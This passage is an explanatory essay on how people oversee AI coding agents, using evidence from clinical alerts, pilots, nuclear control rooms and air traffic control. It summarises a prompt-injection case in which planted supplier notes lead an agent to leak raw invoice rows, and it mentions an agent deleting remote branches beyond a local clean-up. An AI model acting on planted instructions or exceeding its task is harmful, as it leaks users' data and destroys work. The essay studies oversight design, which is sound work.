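These comparisons are between clinicians, so they don't prove that adding a reminder would cause the same clinician to accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders and found no general decline in acceptance over the following months. However, in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. On this evidence, the number of reminders and their repetition seem to cause fatigue more consistently than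 the passage of time.

At worst, trivial alerts could make people ignore serious ones. TinyFish, a software vendor, describes a hospital where interruptive drug alerts rose sixfold after it changed its records system. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. The new system may also have sorted alerts by severity differently, so the extra alerts may not explain the whole fall.

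Ancker's study did not assess whether clinicians were right to override alerts, and many overrides are sensible. Similarly, Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users approve them out of fatigue.

### Arriving without context

Checkpoints free the approver to do other work in between, but each request then interrupts that work. Latorella (1998), in *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, interrupted fourteen airline pilots with air traffic control instructions as they flew simulated approaches. She notes that pilots normally handle interruptions without trouble, but that accident investigations and basic research show interruptions can harm performance. Colcombe, in a dissertation on cockpit alarms, ran four experiments in which a traffic display interrupted people during a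 tracking or memory task. They did worse at that task when the alarms were more often false. A needless approval request may therefore harm the approver's other work, in addition to taking a few seconds to dismiss.

Timing affects how seriously people take a request. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A programmer would probably read a request more carefully after finishing a piece of their own work than halfway through it.

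The approver then has to find out what led to the request, because an action that is harmless by itself may complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instructions.

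Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen can help. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different screen, and gave everyone twelve requests from agents. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
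| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's original restriction and showed the exact action awaiting approval, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's description. It then stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, with links to the events behind that statement. In the invoice case, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The screen did not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

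Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with this arrangement than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people with either screen approved 7 of the 30 harmful requests. A sentence or two may be too short to explain a long chain.

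The short description was the worst of these screens, but it would score higher than the consequence screen on harmful requests caught per hour, because people answered it so quickly. Dividing the harmful requests that people refused by the typical decision time gives roughly 50 an hour with the short description and 41 with the consequence screen.

These decision times are probably much shorter than a real approval needs. The workflows had at most twelve steps, the evidence was already on the screen, and the volunteers weren't switching between this and other work. Even after spending more than half a minute on each harmful request, they approved between a quarter and a third of them. A programmer returning to an agent that has changed twenty files might need several minutes to understand one request.

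Suppose the programmer from the branch-cleaning example spends five minutes on each of three checkpoints. That takes fifteen minutes, the same as answering sixty per-action requests at fifteen seconds each. In five minutes the programmer can open the log and see which branches a delete command would match, while fifteen seconds is barely enough to read the command.

### Pilots asked for their consent

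People can make bad decisions even when they have context. Airline pilots approve the actions of automated systems while flying the aircraft themselves, and they still miss serious problems. When automation acts only if the pilot agrees, aviation researchers call it management by consent.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions on matters such as route and altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed. They examined how detection depended on the type of conflict, time pressure and display design.

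*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper on this work, defines the two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong for the situation, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want, perhaps by doing more or less than the pilot intended.

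Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, and they did worse under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to the automation giving poor feedback and to pilots finding it hard to predict what it would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a real case of automation doing more than the pilot asked. On some aircraft, when the pilot selects a different landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect the limits. Pilots often miss the deletion because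 they check whether the automation has done what they asked and have no reason to check for anything else.

The agent that deleted remote branches during a local clean-up made a similar mistake. An approver who asks only whether the command will remove the old branches will correctly answer yes. Asking what else the command will change is more likely to expose the problem.

Poor displays make such problems harder to see. In a simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson and Sarter compared graphic and text displays, and Hahn and Hansman, in *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, compared spoken, written and graphic clearances. Hahn and Hansman suggest combining text with graphics because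 each helps people think in a different way. For an agent's delete command, that might mean showing the command next to a list of the branches it would remove.

The evidence conflicts on whether automation should prepare an action before the pilot approves it. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they responded slowly or incorrectly, for example by looking for a fault in the autopilot. Hahn and Hansman also planted unacceptable clearances, but their results, from a small sample, suggested that automatic loading might help pilots catch them by freeing attention for what the clearance meant. Preparing an action automatically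 could leave people more effort for judging it, or it could remove the work through which they would have noticed the error.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) also linked poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation. Misplaced confidence in controllers would explain why pilots accepted bad clearances. The link with distrust is harder to explain, since distrust should make people check more. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well.

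### Consent and veto

Under management by exception, the automation goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action. This differs most from management by consent when the person does nothing, because under consent the work then stops.

Vetoes take less effort when nearly every action is harmless, but the person has to decide when to use one. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals to let aircraft choose their routes more freely and leave air traffic controllers to manage the exceptions. They describe intervention as a dilemma, because a controller who steps in early may have little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for better evidence may leave little time to act.

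An agent might announce that it will deploy in ten minutes unless the programmer objects. This kind of veto is reasonable for a test server that the programmer can restore. For a live database, it provides no protection if the programmer is at lunch. Requiring consent is safer in that case, but only if the programmer reads the request. Someone who approves every request without reading it prevents no more failures than someone who is absent under a veto, and also spends time on the approvals.

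### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to examine how the number of requests might affect safety. The reviewer in the simulation is imaginary, and becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. For a reviewer who has already received *ℓ* requests, reliability is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *r* is the chance of stopping a dangerous action and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, meaning the number of requests they can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes at first. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each request. It is 80% at a load of 35, 50% at 50 and 20% at 65, where it stays.

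Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many were deliberately difficult to judge. Some dangerous ones were disguised, such as an encoded deletion command, and some harmless ones looked alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and an AI model scored the rest. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran without review. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions should go to review so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

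| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was worse than the best setting at all three capacities. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stopped about 48 of these under the best setting, which sent 80 actions, but only about 36 when sent all 125. If each request takes the same time, the best setting stops about twice as many of these actions per hour of review.

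Safety rises as the reviewer receives more of the agent's actions, then falls. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. In a separate calculation, Turan instead treats the reviewer as perfectly reliable and counts letting through an action that should have been blocked as fifty times worse than a needless request. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to send the reviewer almost everything.

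A real reviewer makes mistakes even when fresh, so the true losses could be higher than in the simulation. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, so spreading the 125 requests over a week would not change the simulated result, though it probably would make a difference to a real person.

The order of the requests also matters. In the model, harmless requests do damage only by tiring the reviewer before dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding more requests at the end could never make the outcome worse, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five. A person reviewing a finished batch could sort it this way, but this isn't possible when an agent waits for approval, because it sends its requests in the order of its work.

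It is also not always clear which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. An organisation would have to decide how much risk to accept before it could set a sensible threshold.

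The model is a useful reason to think that extra requests can reduce safety, but an employer can't use it to work out how many requests are too many. That would require measuring how real reviewers' accuracy changes as they answer more requests, with failures as rare as they are in real work.

### Fewer requests, with more in them

The clinical findings suggest removing repeated requests first. If a programmer has allowed an agent to run the project's tests, asking again before each run adds nothing. Removing irrelevant alerts seems to help, though the gain may be small. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital removed the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards.

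Batching also reduces the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. This lets the reviewer see how the actions relate, which could help with cases like the invoice file. Like any review afterwards, batching is safe only for actions that the reviewer can still undo.

TinyFish argues for choosing checkpoints by how far an action's consequences can spread before someone can interrupt them. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps on a separate branch without affecting live software, whereas a purchasing agent can spend money within four steps. The approval screen could also show whether and how an action can be reversed. Hossain and colleagues didn't test such a label, so the argument for it is based more on common sense than on evidence.

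Their results do support showing the user's original instructions, the exact action and the events behind it. But a reviewer may trust a summary of the consequences that is wrong, so Hossain and colleagues want every statement to link to its evidence and every gap in the record to be visible. They also propose an experiment to test whether reviewers notice when summaries are deliberately wrong.

### Friction and separate approvers

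Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, meaning steps that make the approver think before agreeing. The approver might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" TinyFish describes a medical precedent in Paige Prostate, an AI tool that looks for cancer on prostate slides. The pathologist records a judgement before seeing the tool's finding.

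Friction can change what people choose without improving their judgement. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment with the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking cookies. When some options took extra clicks to reach, people shifted strongly towards the easier ones. An extra click on an agent's "approve" button might likewise stop more failures only because people refuse more requests of every kind. A question about the particular action is more likely to help people tell good requests from bad ones, but an approver who sees the same question sixty times a day will probably answer it out of habit. Friction therefore makes most sense at a few consequential checkpoints.

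People may also resist it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance on AI. An employer could check whether the effort is worthwhile by planting known errors among the requests, as airports do with X-ray images. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a planted error a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They admit that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could misuse them to judge staff.

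The last group of proposals concerns the approver's motives. The person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from it, and employers should remove productivity targets that discourage careful review. For example, a programmer with a deadline has a reason to overlook a skipped check before deployment, so a colleague without that deadline may be more willing to refuse approval.

The paper proposes separating the roles but doesn't test the idea. Separating them also takes more attention, because the colleague knows less about the task and needs longer to understand each request. That is probably too much attention to spend on most actions, so the programmer could approve routine changes alone and ask a colleague to approve the deployment.

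## What do nuclear control rooms show about monitoring and checking?

Nuclear control rooms combine continuous monitoring with checkpoints. Operators monitor the plant throughout a shift, and alarms draw their attention to particular problems. Some procedures contain a hold point, a step where work must stop until a named person has checked it. Others require independent verification, in which a second qualified person checks the equipment's state without relying on the first person's word.

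*Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) describes how a crew at a Brazilian plant divides this work. A supervisor is responsible for the plant during the shift, a foreman supervises the operators, and three operators look after the reactor, the steam and electricity side, and the auxiliary equipment. The foreman reads each step of the procedure to the operator, who confirms the instruction, looks at the controls, acts if necessary and reports back. Nearly every planned action involves two people. This arrangement resembles per-action approval, except that the foreman starts each action instead of answering a request, and so always knows which step the crew has reached.

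Checks like these work only if people follow them. At the same plant, a test procedure required the reactor to be cold, but the schedule put the tests just after the reactor had shut down. The supervisor let them go ahead. Alarms sounded constantly, and the reactor operator couldn't tell whether equipment was stopping because of the test or because of a real fault. The supervisor halted the tests after two hours, tried again later, and gave up after another hour. The supervisor could have enforced the requirement but was also trying to keep to the schedule, a conflict of interest that separate approvers are meant to avoid.

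### Monitoring as active search

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied operators at work and found that a plant in normal operation is not quiet, and that watching it is not much like watching Mackworth's clock (*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*). They studied two Canadian plants, one with an older control room built almost entirely from analogue instruments and the other with slightly more computer displays (Roth, *Finishing the Interface Design*). The researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours, according to an earlier paper on the work, *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997).

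The operators' difficulty was picking out the signs that mattered from many meaningless changes, rather than spotting a faint abnormal sign against a quiet background. In a working plant, some equipment is always out for maintenance, readings fluctuate, and some alarms stay lit for reasons the crew already knows.

Operators used their knowledge of the plant to decide where to look. An operator who knows that a colleague is draining a tank expects its level to fall, and can watch for a fall in a tank that nobody is draining. Operators also changed the control room to suit the day's work, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They reduced meaningless changes, made important readings stand out, and created information that the designers hadn't provided. An operator might move an alarm's limit so that it sounded when a tank was full, or leave a chart recorder's door open as a reminder to check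 it.

*How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) reports on about 88 hours of observing eleven operators in a newer, computer-based control room. They used similar strategies to operators in older rooms but carried them out differently. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a related paper, adds that they managed their workload to stay within their limits. They also needed to know more about the interface than operators in older rooms did, because an analogue panel has a fixed place for every reading, whereas on a computer the operator has to choose among many possible displays. The reader of an agent's log has even more to sort out, because commands, output and reasoning all appear in one stream.

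Active monitoring may also help people stay awake. *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators* (Jensen, 2015) found support for that belief among nuclear operators on the night shift.

These studies show that experienced operators monitor actively instead of just waiting for a signal, so the steep declines in laboratory vigilance experiments are a doubtful guide to their work. But none of the studies measured how many faults the operators missed, so they can't show that active monitors catch more than passive ones.

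In one incident at the Brazilian plant, this kind of attention caught a problem that had no alarm. While the crew was starting up the reactor, an employee walking around the plant noticed a leak in an auxiliary tank. A low level in that tank could have shut the reactor down automatically, but the control room showed the level only on a side-panel chart. The employee phoned the control room, and the operator asked a colleague to check the chart to see how fast the level was falling. An alarm or a risk gate covers only the problems that somebody thought of beforehand, while a person looking around can notice others.

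A programmer could monitor an agent in a similar way. Before the branch clean-up, they might list the few facts that would reveal trouble, such as the number of branches on the server, the files changed outside the project and the money spent. They could keep those on screen, hide routine test output, and check the server after each deletion. This takes some preparation but leaves much less to read than the full log.

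### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of what the system held. The operators could have stopped the loss by closing a backup valve, or made up for it by leaving the emergency pumps running. Instead they cut back the pumps, and part of the reactor core melted.

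A light on the control panel had misled the operators. It showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. An agent's report that it has deleted only local branches could mislead a programmer in the same way if it describes the command the agent meant to run rather than what is now on the server.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission that investigated it found that the control room had no system for suppressing unimportant alarms, and that some key indicators were where operators couldn't see them. The commission concluded that the room might have been adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident.

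A shift supervisor told the TMI Commission that, even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. With so many lit on an ordinary day, operators could learn very little from any one of them. Maintenance tags also hung on the panel, and one hid an indicator light.

The operators were present, had the authority to act, and had an action that would have worked, but they failed to recognise what was wrong. Watching the same panel more would probably not have helped much, because they already had a wrong explanation for what they saw. By one account, the suggestion to close the backup valve came from a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift.

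### How many alarms can one person handle?

Industry has since tried to quantify how many alarms an operator can handle, mainly in EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both apply to chemical works and refineries as well as power stations. The magazine *Chemical Engineering* reports that they treat a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes, as the most an operator can manage.

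A separate limit applies to short bursts of alarms. A glossary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage effectively, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At Three Mile Island, the first hundred alarms would have been ten times the ten-alarm threshold even if spread over ten minutes.

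These limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff wrote the guidance, rather than on an experiment showing that operators start to fail above twelve alarms an hour. They are best read as an informed warning about the order of magnitude.

That is still useful for agents. If the clean-up and deployment job produces sixty approval requests in an hour, the programmer gets five times as many interruptions as the guidance allows for an operator who has little else to do. The comparison is inexact, because approving a test run takes less effort than dealing with a pump fault. But IChemE's glossary defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, and most permission requests would not meet that definition.

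A daily average can hide short periods of overload. *EEMUA 191 implications of revision 3 on KPIs* explains that the guide's third edition uses the mean number of alarms per ten minutes to assess steady running. For upsets, it uses the number of alarms in each day's worst ten minutes, averaged over a month. An employer could measure approval requests the same way. A person can easily handle twelve requests spread over a working day, but not twelve in five minutes, and requests may well arrive together because something has gone wrong.

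Some plants have reduced the number of alarms during an upset. EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from an electricity research institute, notes that a plant often produces hundreds of alarms in the first minutes after a trip (a sudden automatic shutdown). At one plant described by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the alarm system switches to a second mode after a trip and hides alarms that carry little information, though operators can still retrieve them. The Brazilian plant's system had no such adjustment, so it kept producing alarms that made sense only for a running reactor.

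Fixing a few bad alarms can also greatly reduce how often alarms go off. In a university project at one industrial site, Snelgar traced the causes of the worst alarms over six months and identified improvements that could cut the alarm rate by 40%.

### How often does a checker miss an error?

Nuclear engineers have to estimate how often people make mistakes, because those mistakes can disable safety equipment. Their best-known source of figures is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, drafted in 1980 and completed in 1983. It includes estimates of how likely a person checking someone else's work is to miss an error.

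| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written material | 0.2 |
| Routine check with written material, such as a checklist | 0.1 |
| One-of-a-kind check, when something has put the checker on alert | 0.05 |
| Check that requires the checker to take part actively, such as by making a measurement | 0.01 |

By these figures, a checklist halves the misses of a routine check, and an active measurement cuts them by another factor of ten, probably because its result doesn't depend on how carefully the checker reads. For a programmer checking a command that deletes all branches matching a pattern, reading the command is a routine check, while running the pattern in a mode that only lists the matching branches is closer to a measurement.

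Measuring takes longer, though. Suppose the programmer faces 100 bad commands, and a routine check with a checklist takes one minute while a measurement takes five. The routine checks catch 90 in 100 minutes, and the measurements catch 99 in 500 minutes. The nine extra catches take 400 more minutes, so routine checks catch far more per hour. The extra time is worthwhile only where a miss would be very harmful, which is a reason to reserve hold points for a few steps.

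The figures are largely expert estimates. Swain and Guttmann had little data on checking, and they gave each figure a margin of roughly a factor of five in either direction, so someone doing a routine check with a checklist might miss anywhere from one error in fifty to one in two.

Later studies have done little to narrow that range. The US Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study, supported by the NRC and described in an NRC report, compared the predictions of several such methods with how real crews performed in a simulator. But it tested predictions about crews handling whole emergencies, so it provides little evidence of how often one person overlooks another's error. Risk analysts usually count a task as a success if one crew member makes a mistake and another corrects it, which makes the first person's mistakes hard to see in the results.

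In the image searches by Wolfe's group, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer. By this indirect test, a miss rate of 0.1 is plausible for a checker who finds errors fairly often, but probably too optimistic for someone approving the commands of an agent that hardly ever fails.

### What a second checker adds

Two checkers who each miss a tenth of all errors will together miss a hundredth only if they are independent, meaning that an error missed by the first is no harder for the second to notice than any other. But the same misleading display may fool them both, or the second may look less carefully because the first has already signed.

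Swain and Guttmann handle this with formulas, for different levels of dependence, that give the chance that the second checker misses an error the first has missed. The formulas use *p*, the second checker's chance of missing an error when working independently. In the table, *p* is 0.1 and the first checker also misses a tenth of errors.

| Dependence | Formula | Second checker's miss rate when *p* = 0.1 | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
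|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p* | 0.1 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 0.229 | 23 |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Each formula amounts to assuming that the second checker sometimes repeats the first one's mistake and otherwise works independently. Under low dependence, the second checker repeats the mistake one time in twenty, so the miss rate is 1/20 × 1 + 19/20 × *p*, the formula in the table. The mistake is repeated one time in seven under moderate dependence and half the time under high dependence.

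The first checker catches 900 of the 1,000 errors. An independent second checker catches 90 more, while a highly dependent one catches 45. If both checkers spend the same time on each item, the second catches at most a tenth as many errors per hour as the first, and only a twentieth as many under high dependence.

When dependence between two checkers is high, choosing a more careful second checker helps little. Someone who would miss only 1% of errors when working alone still misses 50.5% of the errors the first checker missed, compared with 10% for an ordinary checker who is fully independent. An employer with a fixed amount of attention to give would therefore do better to separate the two checks than to make the second one more thorough.

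For an agent's deployment, that means giving the colleague different evidence. If the colleague reads the agent's summary and the programmer's note that it looks fine, the dependence is probably high. It should be lower if they look at the server themselves and write down what they expect to change before reading either. If that account is right, the supervisor who arrived at Three Mile Island had an advantage because they hadn't spent two hours with the wrong explanation.

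The formulas are rough, because an analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement and the fractions of one in twenty, one in seven and one in two are conventions rather than measurements. The formulas also leave out the possibility that one failure makes the next less likely, as when an operator who forgets to start one pump is then more careful with the second. A checker who has just caught an error might likewise read the next few items more closely.

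### What carries over to agents

An agent is harder to oversee than a reactor, partly because its actions are less constrained. A plant obeys known physics, so operators can test one reading against another. When the Brazilian crew heard that the tank was leaking, they could confirm it from the falling level on the chart. When an agent reports what it did, a programmer may not know what else should have changed if the report is true.

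Conditions in a nuclear plant also change slowly enough for operators to think before acting. At the end of one shift at a Brazilian plant, pressure in the cooling system rose from 33 to 36 bar, above a limit of 34, and the automation shut off one of the three circuits removing heat from the reactor. Operators from two crews discussed whether to bypass the automation, which would have broken the rules, or to lower the pressure. An agent's commands leave no time for such a discussion, so hold points matter more for its irreversible actions than for most events in a plant.

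Nuclear operators also differ from the people who oversee agents. The senior operators in Brazil had more than ten years of experience and worked from detailed written procedures, whereas an agent may do a job that nobody has written a procedure for. Written procedures can also have faults. One at the Brazilian plant required a key to stay locked in position throughout a test, but the key had no lock, so an operator had to hold it there for about half an hour.

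A crew of five around the clock provides 120 hours of human attention a day for one reactor. Plants accept that the crew will catch very few problems per hour because missing even one could be disastrous. Hardly anyone could afford that much staffing for a coding agent, but the less labor-intensive practices transfer well. A programmer can choose what to watch, keep the number of requests low, check the state of the server instead of the agent's account of it, and use a second checker only for the few steps that nobody can undo.

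## What do air traffic controllers show about watching and stepping in?

Air traffic controllers also watch a screen for hours, but unlike nuclear operators, who mostly watch a plant run by itself, they mostly see the results of their own instructions. *Designing for Safety* (Hoekstra, 2002) describes the usual arrangement, in which one controller, sometimes with a planner's help, is responsible for keeping apart all the aircraft in a block of airspace called a sector. Pilots follow the controller's directions. Between airports, aircraft must typically stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

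A controller who has just told one aircraft to descend and another to turn knows where both are going and why. Someone watching the same screen who didn't give those instructions has to work this out from the moving symbols. A person who directs an agent step by step and one who only reads its log differ in much the same way.

### From directing traffic to watching it

In the 1990s, aviation authorities considered giving airlines and pilots more freedom over their routes. In the boldest version, called Free Flight, pilots would be responsible for keeping their aircraft apart from others, and controllers would monitor them. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, warned that controllers in a monitoring role might lose some situation awareness, memory and vigilance.

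Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) compared active control with passive monitoring in a simulator, with controllers who worked under both arrangements. The paper's abstract reports 18 participants. A later summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, reports 14, and the results below come from that summary. Under active control, participants looked for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close, and issued instructions to separate them. Under passive monitoring, they only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict. Traffic averaged either 11 or 17 aircraft. Both arrangements used the same traffic patterns, with routes and call signs changed so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

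Participants missed about 15% of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. Monitoring didn't significantly change the share they missed, but they noticed conflicts an average of 197 seconds ahead when monitoring, compared with 251 seconds when directing traffic. This delay occurred only in heavy traffic, where they noticed conflicts nearly two minutes later when monitoring.

The equal miss rates are less reassuring for AI agents than for air traffic control. A controller who notices a conflict two minutes late may still have time to turn an aircraft, but after the same delay a programmer is too late to stop a delete command.

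Workload did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, either in participants' ratings or on the objective measures, perhaps because the work of resolving conflicts offset the easier detection. Monitors gave later warnings only when they had more to watch, which is a reason to doubt that people who only monitor could each cover more agents.

The evidence that directing traffic improves memory is weaker. Participants recalled 17% of aircraft altitudes after directing traffic and 6% after monitoring, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. After either task, they recalled fewer than 30% of horizontal positions. An active controller's picture of the traffic may consist more of plans and expected problems than of exact positions. The unstructured airspace was new to the participants, so practice might shorten the monitoring delay.

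Controllers can also miss problems when they are giving the instructions themselves. In *En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008) analysed 1,965 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which US controllers had let aircraft get too close to each other. In about 70% of them, investigators reported that the controller had failed to detect something on the radar display, understand it or foresee what would happen next.

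### A conflict aid that fails

Software can help controllers detect conflicts between aircraft. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reported two experiments in which experienced controllers used such an aid in simulated Free Flight. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload, but when the aid was unreliable, they detected one particular conflict better without it. This resembles the automation complacency that Parasuraman had found in the flight simulator.

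An aid can help controllers catch more conflicts overall while making them less likely to notice the ones it misses. Suppose a controller working alone would catch 70 of 100 conflicts. With an aid that flags 90, the controller deals with all 90 but notices only four of the other ten, instead of the seven they would have caught alone. The total rises from 70 to 94, but if the ten unflagged conflicts include the most dangerous ones, the aid may still leave people worse off.

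Real aids also raise false alarms. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) describes a US tool that uses flight plans to predict conflicts 10 to 20 minutes ahead. Traffic changes so much in that time that many predictions are wrong, and controllers find the tool more useful for planning than for warning of immediate danger.

### Taking over from another controller

Controllers hand over their positions several times a shift, and US facilities have a set procedure for it. The incoming controller studies the sector's maps and the latest notices, then watches the radar display and the outgoing controller at work. The outgoing controller gives a recorded spoken briefing from a checklist, including any special requests and agreements with other controllers. After the handover, the outgoing controller stays to watch, usually for less than 30 seconds.

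The incoming controller also has to understand the outgoing controller's plan, which may require a certain aircraft to turn within the next ten minutes. Bailey and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the incoming controller takes over without understanding the plan, relying on a general feel for the sector from past experience.

For decades, US records seemed to show that controllers were most error-prone just after taking over a position. The records count operational errors, most of which involve aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006), in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, found that a high share of errors came in the first 20 minutes at a position, at all types of facility. But investigators blamed the handover briefing for only a small share of errors.

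Raw error counts are misleading because far fewer controllers work the twelfth ten-minute period at a position than the first, which every controller works. Earlier researchers couldn't correct for this because labour agreements kept the records of ordinary shifts confidential. Bailey eventually obtained about 1.4 million sign-on records for 2006 from the six centres with the most errors, and compared them with 290 errors there. The last column below is calculated from those counts.

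| Minutes since taking over | Errors | Controllers still at the position | Errors per million controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 37 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 34 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 43 |
| 40–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 29 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 51 |
| 90–100 | 4 | 160,713 | 25 |
| 110–120 | 4 | 66,204 | 60 |

The number of errors falls from 52 in the first ten minutes to 4 in the last ten minutes of the second hour, but the rate per controller does not fall in the same way. The last two rates are based on only four errors each, so the difference between them means little.

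These records give little support to the idea that controllers perform much worse just after a handover. Bailey estimated that handovers might explain 14 of the 52 errors in the first ten minutes, based on how much higher the error rate was then than in the next ten. But that estimate used rounded rates, and the full counts give only four or five extra errors. The rate rises by more than that between the second and third ten-minute intervals, when nobody has just taken over.

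Handovers could still be harder than the figures suggest. The correction accounts for how many controllers were working but not for how much traffic they had. Controllers usually relieve each other when traffic is light, so the first ten minutes after a handover should be easier than average. An average error rate in those minutes could therefore hide some weakness. The handover procedure may also prevent some errors.

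### What goes wrong in a handover

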